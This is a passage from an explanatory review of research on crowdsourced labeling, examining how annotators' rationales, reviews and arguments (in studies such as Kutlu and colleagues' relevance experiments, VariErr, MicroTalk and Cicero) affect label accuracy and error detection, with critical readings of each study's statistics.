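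Dawid-Skene weighting raised the accuracy of the plain labels only from 84% to 86% and left the labels with passages at 92%. If a few careless people had caused the plain version's lower accuracy, the weighting should have recovered much of the loss. Kutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that the requirement had already kept out some poor responses. But most workers judged too few pages for the weighting to work well, so careless newcomers could still account for much of the remaining gap.

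Neither paper reports a significance test. A difference of eight points over 700 pages is too large to be explained by which pages the researchers happened to pick. Chance differences in which workers took part are a bigger concern, because about 33 people did half the work in each version. A few busy workers clicking at random could lower the plain version's score, and a test that treated all 3,500 judgments as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole workers, with each person's judgments kept together, would be a better way to measure how much the gap varies.

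The experiment is good evidence that requiring a passage in this task produced better labels, but much weaker evidence that a given worker judges better when asked for one.

### Sending the passage to a reviewer

McDonnell and colleagues also tried having other workers review the ratings and passages. After one worker rated a page and copied a passage from it, four reviewers each saw the page with that rating and passage. Each reviewer said whether they agreed with the rating, gave a different one if they did not, and explained their decision in their own words. Each review also paid five cents, and practised workers took 26 seconds to complete one.

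Some reviews corrected obvious slips. For the query about adopting dogs, one worker chose "Definitely Not Relevant" but pasted a passage about dogs needing new homes. The reviewer changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant", noting that the worker's passage showed why the page was useful. Another reviewer lowered a dog-rescue site from "Definitely Relevant" to "Probably Relevant" because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably in the United States, although the description of the search did not mention a country.

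The researchers compared the ratings before and after review with the gold labels:

| | Wrong after review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| First worker wrong | 4% | 18% |
| First worker right | 0% | 78% |

Reviewers fixed 18 of every 22 errors (82%) and added none, which raised the accuracy of the labels in this table from 78% to 96%. Kutlu and colleagues describe the table as if it showed the work of one reviewer, but it most likely shows the combined verdict of four. They report the same 96% accuracy for four reviewers combined, and only 85% for one worker and one reviewer. A project that pays for a single review should therefore not expect to fix 82% of its errors.

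The 85% may understate the accuracy of a single reviewer, because the researchers labeled a page "not relevant" whenever the first worker and the reviewer disagreed, which discarded every correct change from "not relevant" to "relevant". Even so, one worker and one reviewer cost ten cents a page and do as well as five plain judgments costing 25 cents. With four reviewers, the total is also 25 cents and the labels are 96% accurate, about as close to the gold labels as those of the researcher who judged 200 pages blind.

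It is unclear how much the copied passage contributed. Nobody tested reviewers who saw Tom's rating without his passage, or workers who wrote an explanation without seeing any earlier rating. Checking someone else's answer may be easier than judging from scratch, and writing an explanation may itself make people more careful. The four reviewers' high agreement with each other (a reported kappa of 0.85) is also partly expected, because they all started from the same rating and passage.

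### Discarding labels with unusual passages

Passages can also help combine several workers' labels. McDonnell and colleagues reasoned that workers paid per task will look for the first convincing passage, so accurate workers should often copy the same lines. A worker whose passage resembles nobody else's may have misread the page or pasted something at random. The researchers therefore discarded labels with unusual passages before taking a vote.

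Their better method scores the similarity of every pair of passages for a page from 0 to 1, based on how many characters match. It sets a threshold by rounding the highest score down to the nearest tenth, then keeps each label whose passage reaches that threshold with at least one other passage.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate a page relevant, while Carl, Dina and Ed rate it not relevant. A simple majority vote gives "not relevant" by three to two. Ana's and Ben's passages have a similarity of 0.87, Ana's and Carl's have 0.82, and every other pair is below 0.8. The threshold is 0.8, so the method keeps the labels from Ana, Ben and Carl and drops the other two, which changes the result to "relevant" by two to one. The method keeps Carl's label even though he disagrees with Ana and Ben, because it compares only the passages.

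In the 2016 experiment, the overlap method raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96% on the yes-or-no question and from 84% to 91% on the three-level question. A simpler method that always kept the three most similar passages reached 93% and 91%. Unlike Dawid-Skene weighting, the overlap method can catch a mistake on a single page by a worker who is usually right, and it works for workers who have judged only a few pages.

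The method also has weaknesses. Careless workers who paste the opening lines of every page will match each other, while a careful worker who finds better evidence further down will look unusual. If two workers type the fixed sentence for pages without useful text, their similarity is 1, the threshold becomes 1, and the method discards every label whose passage does not exactly match another. The two workers whose labels remain may have given different ratings.

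### A larger repeat with lower accuracy

The same team repeated the passage task on a much larger set of pages in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). They collected 24,955 judgments of 4,991 pages from TREC's 2014 web test, again with five workers per page. Because every worker had to copy a passage, the study cannot show whether the requirement helped.

| Way of combining five labels | 2016 experiment | 2018 repeat |
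|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92% | 79.9% |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 79.8% |
| Overlap filter, then majority vote | 96% | 77.9% |
| Overlap filter, then Dawid-Skene | 96% | 74.9% |

Accuracy was about 12 points lower than before, and the filter now made results worse. Several things had changed at once. Workers saw TREC's saved copies of the pages, some with missing images or videos, and the official search descriptions were only a sentence long. The researchers had also chosen pages that were useful for ranking search systems, whereas the earlier sample was largely random. Some of the drop came from the gold labels, many of which the researchers found doubtful when they examined disagreements by hand.

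Kutlu and colleagues also list a pay cut, from ten cents to five, among the changes. A cut could explain worse work, but the earlier papers show that pay was the same in both main studies. McDonnell and colleagues paid ten cents only in the pilot, and paid five cents for every version in the main experiment that produced the 92%. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the same experiment, gives the same figure.

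One deliberate change in the repeat, to the order in which workers judged pages, clearly improved accuracy. In 2016, workers received pages from different searches in random order and might go from dog adoption to a musical and back. In the repeat, they judged pages for one search topic until none were left before moving to the next, as TREC's own assessors do. The researchers tested both orders on the same 370 pages, with five workers per page in each. Majority-vote accuracy was 78.1% with one topic at a time and 67.3% in random order. Workers who kept switching topics tended to overrate pages, probably because they never settled on how much relevant content was enough.

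The random order is closer to the 2016 method, so the drop under similar conditions was nearer 25 points than 12. Five workers who had all copied passages scored 67.3%, far below the 84% that five workers had reached without passages on the earlier pages. The pages and gold labels were different, so this does not show that passages stopped working, but it does show that requiring them doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. The order of the pages also mattered about as much here as the passages had in 2016, and putting pages in order costs nothing. Both versions in the 2016 experiment used random order, so nobody knows how much passages would add to a task that already keeps workers on one topic.

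The repeat also casts doubt on whether having to find a passage deters cheating. In 2,878 judgments (11.5%), the passage came from a document other than the one being judged. The researchers counted these only after collecting the data, and workers apparently learned or guessed that nobody was checking. An automatic check at submission would have been easy to add.

Kutlu and colleagues later acknowledged the conflicting results for the overlap filter and left the explanation to future work. The filter may have kept groups of workers who made the same careless choice, and it always leaves fewer votes to correct individual mistakes. Discarding labels gives Dawid-Skene less evidence about each worker, which may be why combining it with the filter did worst. Until someone finds out when overlap indicates accurate judgments, a project should test the filter on pages with known answers before relying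 on it.

Despite their lower accuracy, the labels still worked for their intended purpose of ranking competing search systems. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical. Rankings based on the crowd's labels and on TREC's labels for the same pages had a tau of 0.947, above the 0.9 that researchers usually consider good enough. When the researchers instead introduced random errors into 20% of TREC's labels, tau averaged 0.882. The crowd seems to have disagreed with TREC mostly on pages that make little difference to the rankings.

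### Evidence from other teams

As of 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with and without copied passages. The nearest independent experiment is an earlier one by Hosseini and colleagues (2012). According to Kutlu and colleagues, it compared a simple relevance task with a more elaborate one in which workers had to enter the first word of the sentence that confirmed or refuted the page's relevance. With three workers per page and Dawid-Skene weighting, accuracy was 75% for the simple task and 82% for the elaborate one.

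This fits the idea that making workers look for evidence improves their labels, but the elaborate task also included two test questions instead of one and advertised the search topic so that people who knew or cared about the subject would choose it. Kutlu and colleagues could not tell whether anyone checked the words workers entered. The seven-point gain reflects the task design as a whole, and searching for a sentence may have contributed a lot of it or none.

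Later studies of fact-checking compare workers who copied text with workers who wrote their own. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers rated statements about COVID-19, chose a web page as their source and had to justify the rating. In their justifications, 48% used only text copied from the chosen page and 46% used only their own words. Workers who copied text made slightly fewer errors. However, the paper also treats free text as a sign of better workers, because they may have reworked what they read. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) extends the analysis to several batches of workers and again finds slightly fewer errors with copied text. Workers chose how to justify their ratings, so careful workers may have preferred to copy. Because every worker had to give a justification, the studies cannot show the effect of requiring one.

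## Using reasons to separate mistakes from real disagreement

The low accuracy in the 2018 repeat of the relevance experiment was calculated by assuming that TREC was right whenever it disagreed with the crowd. But when two people disagree about whether a page is relevant, one of them may have misread it, or both may have read it properly and want different things from a relevant page. The labels are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes shows only how popular each answer is, not why people chose it. Treating every disagreement as a mistake would throw out defensible judgments, but accepting every label would keep many careless ones. Rationales at least give a researcher something to check when deciding whether a disagreement is a mistake.

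### Refereeing disagreements about search results

Kutlu and colleagues used the passages from the repeat to examine 200 pages on which most of the five workers had disagreed with TREC. They picked 25 pages from each of six groups, defined by TREC's label and by whether none, one or two of the workers had agreed with it, and added 50 more at random. Two of the researchers judged every page before seeing anyone else's label. They then looked at TREC's label and the workers' labels and passages, recorded whether they agreed or disagreed with TREC "strongly" or "slightly", and met to settle on one verdict. "Slightly" meant they found the other label reasonable too. The process took about 30 hours.

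They also gave a verdict on each of the 1,000 individual labels that workers had given these pages:

| Referees' verdict | TREC's 200 labels | Workers' 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | 51.5% | 51% |
| Mistake | 21.5% | 37% |
| Different idea of relevance | 20% | 6% |
| Other, such as an ambiguous search description | 7% | 6% |

The referees disagreed with TREC on nearly half of the pages, or 47% after adjusting for how common each group is in the full dataset. If they were right about all of these, the crowd's accuracy in the repeat was about 89% instead of 80%. If only their strong disagreements with TREC are counted, it was roughly 85%. Both estimates assume that TREC and the crowd were right wherever they agreed.

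Some mistakes are easy to diagnose from the passage a worker pastes as a reason. One search asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. A TREC assessor accepted a page that was not the website and did not give its address, but TREC's assessors left no reasons, so nobody can say why. A crowd worker wrongly accepted a different page and pasted a description of the disease, which suggests that the worker thought the searcher wanted to read about the illness. The referees found this misunderstanding in 46 of the 80 labels they inspected for that search, so a clearer description of the search would probably have helped. In a search for quotations from Sun Tzu, another worker pasted one but chose "Definitely Not Relevant". That worker seems to have misclicked or misread the scale.

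Misunderstandings and overlooked content each account for about 40% of the workers' mistakes. Spam makes up 16%, and contradictions like the Sun Tzu one only 3%. Kutlu and colleagues estimate that perfect instructions could prevent up to 43% of the mistakes, but overlooked content is harder to fix.

Passages can also show that people drew different conclusions from the same evidence. For a search about how to identify a Norway spruce, four workers pasted passages that included the same description of the tree's height, trunk and shoots. Two chose "Definitely Relevant", one "Probably Relevant" and one "Probably Not Relevant". They seem to have disagreed about how much detail the searcher needed, and it is hard to call any of them wrong. In a search for folk remedies for a sore throat, the TREC assessor apparently didn't count home or herbal remedies. The search description didn't specify whether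 they counted, so the referees attributed seven of the nine disagreements they examined to the description.

Checking the passages also revealed labels that were right by accident, which would still count as correct in an accuracy score. Of the workers' labels that the referees agreed with, 27% came with a passage suggesting that the worker had not reached the label properly, for example because the text came from another page.

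The two referees co-wrote the study and belonged to the team that designed the passage task. They settled on their verdicts after seeing who had given which label. Kutlu and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed before they met. The referees were also more lenient than TREC, overturning 55% of its "not relevant" labels but only 40% of its "relevant" ones, so some of TREC's apparent mistakes may reflect the referees' standards. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed what the original assessors had in mind.

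The comparison between TREC and the crowd is also lopsided, because only the workers had to supply passages. A bad passage can reveal a worker's mistake, but a referee looking at an unexplained TREC label can always suppose that the assessor had a stricter standard. This may partly explain why the referees attributed 20% of TREC's labels to a different idea of relevance, but only 6% of the workers'. The estimate would be fairer if both sides gave reasons and outside referees judged the labels without knowing where each came from.

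### Giving a reason for "not relevant"

The referees found the passages much less useful when a worker had judged a page irrelevant, because no passage can rule out relevant text elsewhere on the page.

Kutlu and colleagues give several examples from the 2016 experiment. One worker, judging a page for someone who wanted the homepage of a Minnesota Public Radio program, pasted a sales pitch for Adobe Flash Player. This makes the label believable, since a page that advertises Flash is unlikely to be a radio program's homepage. Another worker pasted mock Latin for a search about the effect of heat on dogs. Web designers fill empty templates with such text, and the page was in fact unfinished, so the passage is not the junk it appears to be. Some workers used the fixed sentence meant for pages without useful text, which is no more informative than the "N/A" that others typed, because a reader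 cannot tell from either whether the worker searched the whole page or gave up after the first paragraph.

A "not relevant" label is easier to refute than to support. If four workers reject a page and the fifth pastes a passage that plainly answers the search, the fifth is right, even though a majority vote would reject the page. Since overlooked content was one of the two main causes of mistakes, a project could, instead of counting votes, send such pages to a reviewer, who would only need to read the pasted passage.

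For *ArTest*, Hasanain, Barkallah and colleagues (2020) collected 10,529 relevance judgments for 50 Arabic web searches, each with a reason. They offered assessors a menu of reasons for judging a page irrelevant. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the menu drew on the categories from the 2018 analysis, and assessors could write their own reason if nothing on it fitted. One option, that the page had no relevant information, just repeats the label. Another, that the page had no relevant information but linked to a page that might, is more useful because people disagree about whether a link is enough. In the 2018 sample, for example, a TREC assessor judging a search for the lyrics of "Feliz Navidad" had accepted a page that only linked to them.

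The assessors in ArTest had also thought up the searches, so later readers can learn from their reasons what the searcher wanted. The referees in 2018 had to guess this from a one-sentence description.

### Having annotators review their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to review their own reasons after a break, rather than using an outside referee. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a statement (the premise) and decides whether a second statement (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). The 500 items came from an earlier dataset that concentrated on items people had labeled differently, so a lot of disagreement was likely.

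The four annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence justification for each label, for a total of 1,933 justifications. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the justifications for every item, without names and with their own mixed in, and said whether each one made sense for its label. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, so the four together spent 20 minutes on each item.

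A label is kept if at least one annotator who gave it later approves their own reason for it, and otherwise it counts as an error.

In one example, the premise is that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, giving the irrelevant reason that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Everyone, including that annotator, rejected this reason in the second round, so entailment counts as an error.

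The definition works less well on a second item. The premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four annotators later approved both justifications. Another chose contradiction with the justification that the premise is "5 or 6 cents, not $5", then rejected this justification in the second round, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. Contradiction still counts as an error, because only the opinion of the annotator who wrote the justification matters. It probably is an error, but that verdict depends on one person's change of mind.

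| | First round | Approved by the author | Approved by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators stood by 89% of their own justifications, and 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) turned out to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, which can't be right under their own definition because 188 items with errors would require at least 188 errors. They probably counted every item with at least one rejected justification, even if the label itself wasn't an error.

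The rise in agreement is partly automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject makes the remaining labels agree more, whether or not the rejected ones were wrong. The average of 1.5 labels per item that remained after annotators reviewed their own labels is more informative. It shows that much of the original disagreement persisted after they had time to reconsider and had read the opposing reasons.

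Self-review can miss errors and also create them. An annotator who misreads an item the same way twice will keep the mistake. One who reads three justifications for a different answer may lose confidence in a correct label, and a label can be rejected because its justification is poorly written. Nobody labeled the items again without seeing the justifications, so it is unclear how many annotators changed their minds because of them and how many would have done so anyway.

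### Whether the justifications help to find errors

Most projects cannot afford a second round, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other methods could predict which labels the annotators would withdraw. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision scores the whole ranking and reaches 100 if every error comes before every valid label.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
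|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the justifications | 21 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4, reading the justifications | 46 | 31.3 |
| Number of earlier crowd workers (out of 100) who chose the label | 35 | 32.5 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 42 | 40.8 |
| Number of approvals from the other annotators | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as the other annotators on the first 100 labels, but much worse on the full ranking. Current models would probably do better. But counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label found 42 errors in the top 100, only five fewer than the annotators' verdicts on the justifications. The best average precision, 50.4, came from combining that count with statistics from training a small classifier, without using the justifications.

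The justifications were essential for deciding what counted as an error, but they helped surprisingly little in finding errors. This may be because annotators in the second round could see that nobody else had chosen their label. If that made them more willing to withdraw it, label counts would predict withdrawals well even when the lone annotator had a good reason for the label.

### Later work on the same data

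Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data and found that self-rejection depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. An annotator one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting their own justification. For an item one standard deviation above average, the odds were only about 5% higher than usual. Annotators were far more likely to depart from the majority on ambiguous items, but somewhat less likely to reject their own justifications there. (The first finding is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.)

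Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences in how people interpret the items. Another possible explanation is that the annotators wrote equally good justifications and differed mainly in how strictly they judged them, including their own. Across all the second-round verdicts, approval depended strongly on who was judging and barely on who had written the justification. With only four annotators, one harsh judge could produce much of this pattern. In either case, whether a label counts as an error in VariErr depends partly on whose label it was.

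In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested replacing both rounds with language models. Four open models tried to justify each possible label, then scored how well each justification supported its label. They justified nearly every label on nearly every item, while people had justified an average of 1.76 of the three labels per item. After scoring, the best setup's top 100 included 31 of the errors people had identified, and most setups did little better than chance.

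Zuo and colleagues then removed suspected errors from the human labels, trained small language models on the rest, and tested how well these predicted the answers of 100 crowd workers on other items. Removing the errors people had found made the predictions worse, but removing those the language models had found improved the main score (F1, which measures whether the model picks the right labels) in all 24 comparisons. They take this as evidence that the language models are useful for cleaning data. However, in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the predicted proportions of people choosing each label moved further from the true proportions. Some of the 100 crowd workers presumably made mistakes too, so a model trained on labels without those mistakes could match the crowd less closely for that reason alone.

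Other researchers use the same justifications to study the annotators instead of the errors. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats each person's choice of labels and style of explanation as a consistent pattern that a model can learn, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) generates reasoning like a particular annotator's. Both preserve disagreement that a majority vote would discard. But a model that imitates an annotator closely will also learn that annotator's mistakes, unless someone removes them first.

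### Converting explanations into finer scores

With rating scales, people can also disagree because they attach different labels to the same opinion. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had workers rate how completely an answer covered the relevant information in a news article. The options were "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all". Workers also wrote a justification and listed the sentences the answer should have used.

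One question was whether Egypt's ousted president, Mohamed Morsi, had many supporters, and the answer gave numbers only for his opponents. One worker chose "missing all" and another "missing major", but both wrote that the answer was about the wrong side. They had noticed the same fault and disagreed only about the label. Another question was how foreign powers were reacting to an election in Thailand, and the answer attributed to them worries that a Thai candidate had expressed. One worker called the answer correct and complete, almost certainly because they missed the mix-up that another worker pointed out.

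Wadhwa and colleagues collected about 12,600 ratings from eight carefully selected workers. They kept "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0, and used GPT-4 to turn the two middle labels into scores out of 100. GPT-4 received the article, the worker's label and justification, the list of missing sentences, and a scoring guide. The guide deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. The researchers wrote the guide after collecting the ratings, based on what workers had mentioned in 20 of them.

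They illustrate the method with five ratings of answers to the question of why inflation would stay high. The five may not all concern the same answer, so the useful comparison is between GPT-4's score and the average score from three experts who followed the same guide:

| Worker's label | Main point of the justification | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing minor | Comprehensive, but cut off before the end | 80 | 80 |
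| Missing major | Partly correct, missed several factors | 40 | 35 |
| Missing major | Two irrelevant sentences, then accurate reasons with gaps | 40 | 30 |
| Missing major | First sentence wrong, other factors missing | 30 | 27 |
| Missing major | Partly correct, missed the domestic factors | 50 | 23 |

GPT-4 gave its lowest score to the answer with a false opening sentence. The label "missing major" doesn't show this distinction. According to the experts, GPT-4 scored the last answer much too high.

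Over 145 ratings, GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 8.1 points with the scoring guide and 12.9 without it. Ignoring the justifications and giving every "missing minor" 70 and every "missing major" 30 produced a difference of 10.1. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried replacing each score with GPT-4's average for that label, about 79 for "missing minor" and 51 for "missing major", which produced a difference of 8.4. Nearly all of the improvement over the fixed scores of 70 and 30 therefore came from choosing better numbers for the labels, and only 0.3 points came from reading each justification separately. A project on a budget could have a model score a sample of justifications and use the average for each label to score the rest.

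Individual justifications were more useful for ranking answers that had the same label. Among answers rated "missing minor", GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.45 with the experts' average, not far below the 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts. Among those rated "missing major", the experts barely agreed on the order (0.16 to 0.25), and GPT-4 did no better (0.20).

Rescaling did not make the workers agree more. The average correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a success because they wanted finer scores that preserved real differences of opinion. But if much of the disagreement had come from workers attaching different labels to the same opinion, as in the Morsi example, correcting for this should have raised the correlation.

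The design makes such a correction difficult because GPT-4 saw each worker's label. The scoring guide gives a "minor" omission at least 70 points and a "major" one at most 60. If two workers describe the same omission but label it differently, their scores will usually stay at least 10 points apart, and a "missing all" stays at 0 whatever the worker wrote to justify it. The experts saw the labels too, so their scores have the same problem. Scoring the justifications with the labels hidden would show how much of the disagreement was only about what to call the same fault.

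## Showing one worker's reasons to another

In VariErr, annotators read each other's justifications mainly to say whether each one made sense. A project can also show a worker the reasons behind an opposing label and invite them to change their own label. Labels could then improve because writing a reason makes the writer more careful, or because reading one alerts the reader to a mistake. Several studies combine writing and reading, so if the final labels improve, it's unclear which one helped. A persuasive reason for a wrong label could also lead a worker to change a correct one.

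### One round of argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Some of the official guidelines are surprising. Working in a city does not count as living there, but workers may assume that anyone who has held national office lived in that country. They must also rely on the sentence alone, even if they know from elsewhere that the claim is true.

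In the first task, Assess, a worker reads a sentence and answers whether a claim based on it is true or false. In Justify, the worker explains the answer in their own words. In Reconsider, a worker reads an argument for the opposite answer and then keeps or changes their own. In one example, the sentence was a complaint that Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, showed little interest in compromise proposals that the United States should be pressing, and the claim was that Bush lived in the United States. One worker wrote that Bush might have led some other country in the negotiations. Another reasoned that "his secretary of state" must mean the sentence was about President Bush, who would have to live in the country. Both workers had high overall accuracy, although the first one's argument supports the wrong answer.

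Workers have to write an argument for their answer only if the system doesn't have one yet. Suppose Mia is the first to judge a sentence. She answers "false" and writes an argument. Leo also answers "false" and is finished. Sam answers "true", writes an argument and then reads Mia's. If he keeps his answer, later workers who choose "false" will read his argument, and those who choose "true" will read Mia's. If he changes his mind, the system discards his argument. Either way, Mia and Leo never see Sam's argument because they have already left.

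### Writing reasons and reading them

To test the effect on individual workers, Drapeau and colleagues had 51 people only assess sentences and 116 others do all three tasks for every sentence.

| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assess only | 59% |
| All three tasks, before reconsidering | 66% |
| All three tasks, after reconsidering | 71% |

The further five points look like the effect of reading, but the first gap, of seven points, is harder to attribute to writing. Workers answered each sentence before they wrote about it, so the writing could not change that answer. Any benefit must have come from knowing they would have to defend it or from lessons learned on earlier sentences, and reading opposing arguments may have taught them some of those lessons. Only the second group could earn bonuses for good arguments and correct final answers. Drapeau and colleagues also could not rule out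 that the two groups ended up with different kinds of workers, although dropout rates did not differ significantly. But everyone had justified five practice questions during training, so the comparison may understate what writing does for people who have never had to give reasons.

Reading had done little good in an early prototype. Bad arguments moved almost as many workers off correct answers as good arguments corrected. Showing workers arguments for both sides before their first answer did not help either. The researchers therefore looked for "discerning" workers who could tell a good argument from a bad one. Questions from a law school admission test gave inconsistent results. Selecting workers who wrote long justifications worked, but might not carry over to other tasks. They settled on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

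grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula gives a score of about 4 to a ten-word sentence averaging 1.3 syllables per word, and about 12 to a 25-word sentence averaging 1.5. It doesn't measure whether the argument makes sense. Workers counted as discerning if at least four of their five practice justifications scored above the median.

These workers began at 63%, no better than everyone else, but reached 78% after reading opposing arguments, while the whole group gained only five points. The filter thus seems to select people who make better use of arguments, even though most of the arguments they read came from workers it would have rejected. However, the researchers applied the filter after the experiment and had tried others first, so some of the advantage could be luck. When Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tried the same filter in pilots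 for *Cicero*, a later system, it shrank the pool of workers without improving it.

Drapeau and colleagues summarise their result as a rise in individual accuracy from 58% to 78%. The 58% comes from a separate experiment in which workers only assessed sentences, so the 20-point rise combines the effects of writing reasons, reading them and selecting workers.

The researchers also wrote their own arguments and showed them to workers. These changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

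### The whole workflow at equal cost

Collecting arguments costs money that could buy more plain labels. MicroTalk's 20 test sentences were unfavorable to plain labels, because the researchers picked sentences that earlier workers often got wrong. If only 40% of workers get a sentence right, adding workers makes a majority vote less accurate, from 32% with five workers to 15% with 25.

Drapeau and colleagues collected plain labels from 68 workers and ran the full workflow with 37. They then simulated projects with different budgets, drawing workers in random order until the money ran out and repeating this 1,000 times. Every task cost five cents. With budgets of up to $1.20 per sentence, the workflow with discerning workers reached 84% accuracy. Plain labels reached 64% with weighting similar to Dawid-Skene and 58% with a majority vote. At 40 cents per sentence, enough for eight plain labels,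 the workflow reached 77%.

Kutlu and colleagues describe the study as favouring extra plain labels at a fixed budget, but Drapeau and colleagues claim in their abstract an advantage over voting at a range of budgets, based on this simulation. The closest support for Kutlu and colleagues' description is the version that did not select workers, which only matched plain labels at 30 cents. Drapeau and colleagues did not test whether Justify alone was worth its cost. A justified answer costs as much as two plain ones, and nobody simulated a vote among justified answers that workers had no chance to reconsider.

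The simulated budget also leaves out the cost of training workers and rejecting some of them. Workers took a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences with the workflow and 15 without. The budget stopped at $1.20 because the simulation had used every discerning worker by then. Reshuffling the same few people 1,000 times is weak evidence of how a new group would perform.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer to all 20 sentences was "true", so a worker who always answered "true" would have scored 100%. Anything that made workers more willing to infer that someone had lived somewhere would have raised their accuracy, even if they reasoned no better. The experiment therefore cannot show whether arguments also help workers who wrongly answer "true".

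### Relabeling or sorting disputed items

Workers in MicroTalk could appeal to detailed guidelines. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) covers tasks without them. Workers label each item and explain their labels where they disagree. They then read each other's explanations and sort the disputed items into categories, and the requester, who commissioned the labels, decides how to label each category. For example, workers looking for pictures of cars might disagree about toy cars, and the requester could choose one label for all of them.

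Chang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets against plain labeling, both with and without guidelines. In another condition, Revote, workers read the explanations and then relabeled the items. Revote did not beat plain labeling without guidelines, but sorting the disputed items did. A worker can learn from an explanation why someone else counted a toy as a car, but neither of them knows what the requester wants.

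In a further condition, Solo, workers explained and categorised items without seeing anyone else's explanations. Solo's accuracy depends both on the workers' own judgments and on the requester's decisions about the categories, which the researchers simulated, so it doesn't measure only the effect of writing reasons without reading any.

### Live discussion

A worker who reads a stored argument cannot get a reply to a particular objection. In Cicero, two workers who disagree discuss the question in a chat window until one of them ends the conversation. Each may later talk with other partners. Chen and colleagues trained workers in the task and had them practise choosing the best justification from a list. They also gave each guideline a short name so that workers could cite it. They compared live discussion with MicroTalk's one-round method, using 23 sentences, 20 of them from the MicroTalk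 study.

| | One round | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38 |
| Gain in individual accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average worker time per exchange | 13.6 seconds | 225.3 seconds |
| Payment per exchange | 5 cents | 50 cents |

The difference in gains was statistically significant, but a discussion took nearly 17 times as long as reading and reconsidering. Workers had about one discussion per sentence, and each discussion cost 50 cents. In the one-round version, they reconsidered about three-quarters of the sentences, which works out at less than four cents per worker per sentence. Chen and colleagues estimate that combined answers were still about five points more accurate with discussion after allowing for cost, because the one-round method stopped improving as they added workers. They attribute much of the extra time to waiting for partners to reply, and think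 a version without live chat would be cheaper.

Cicero also allows a rough check of whether writing justifications affects accuracy. Everyone in the discussion group justified every first answer, while the one-round group wrote a justification only when the system lacked one. The accuracy of first answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few workers, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect, but it does not support the seven-point gain in MicroTalk.

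The researchers inferred from the transcripts that 79% of changed answers were due to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. No group was told that another worker disagreed without also hearing the reasons, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their answers because of the disagreement alone.

This is a bigger concern in Cicero's second task, a word puzzle based on the game Codenames. Workers had to choose the word that was related to at least one positive clue and to none of the negative ones. In one practice puzzle, the choices were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". "Card" is the best answer because business is related to corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. Discussion raised the accuracy of twelve workers from 66.7% to 98.8%. It may have worked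 so well because the reasons are easy to check, as when a partner points out the other meaning of "knot". But two-thirds of the first answers were right, so workers who met several partners could also have noticed which answer kept coming up. They had a reason to adopt it, because they earned an extra 25 cents for ending a discussion with the right answer.

Workers later answered a few new questions alone. On the sentences about where people had lived, they scored 73.9% after live discussion, 69.3% after the one-round method and 66.7% with no argument. None of these differences was significant, so there is little evidence that discussion taught workers to judge better alone. Chen and colleagues recommend saving argument for the hardest work, such as building test sets, since someone who needs training data may do better to buy more labels and accept some errors.

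### Arguments from people paid to persuade

Workers in MicroTalk and Cicero defended answers they had chosen. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) instead assigned writers answers to defend. The researchers wanted to know whether people could judge a question-answering system's answers by reading arguments for competing options.

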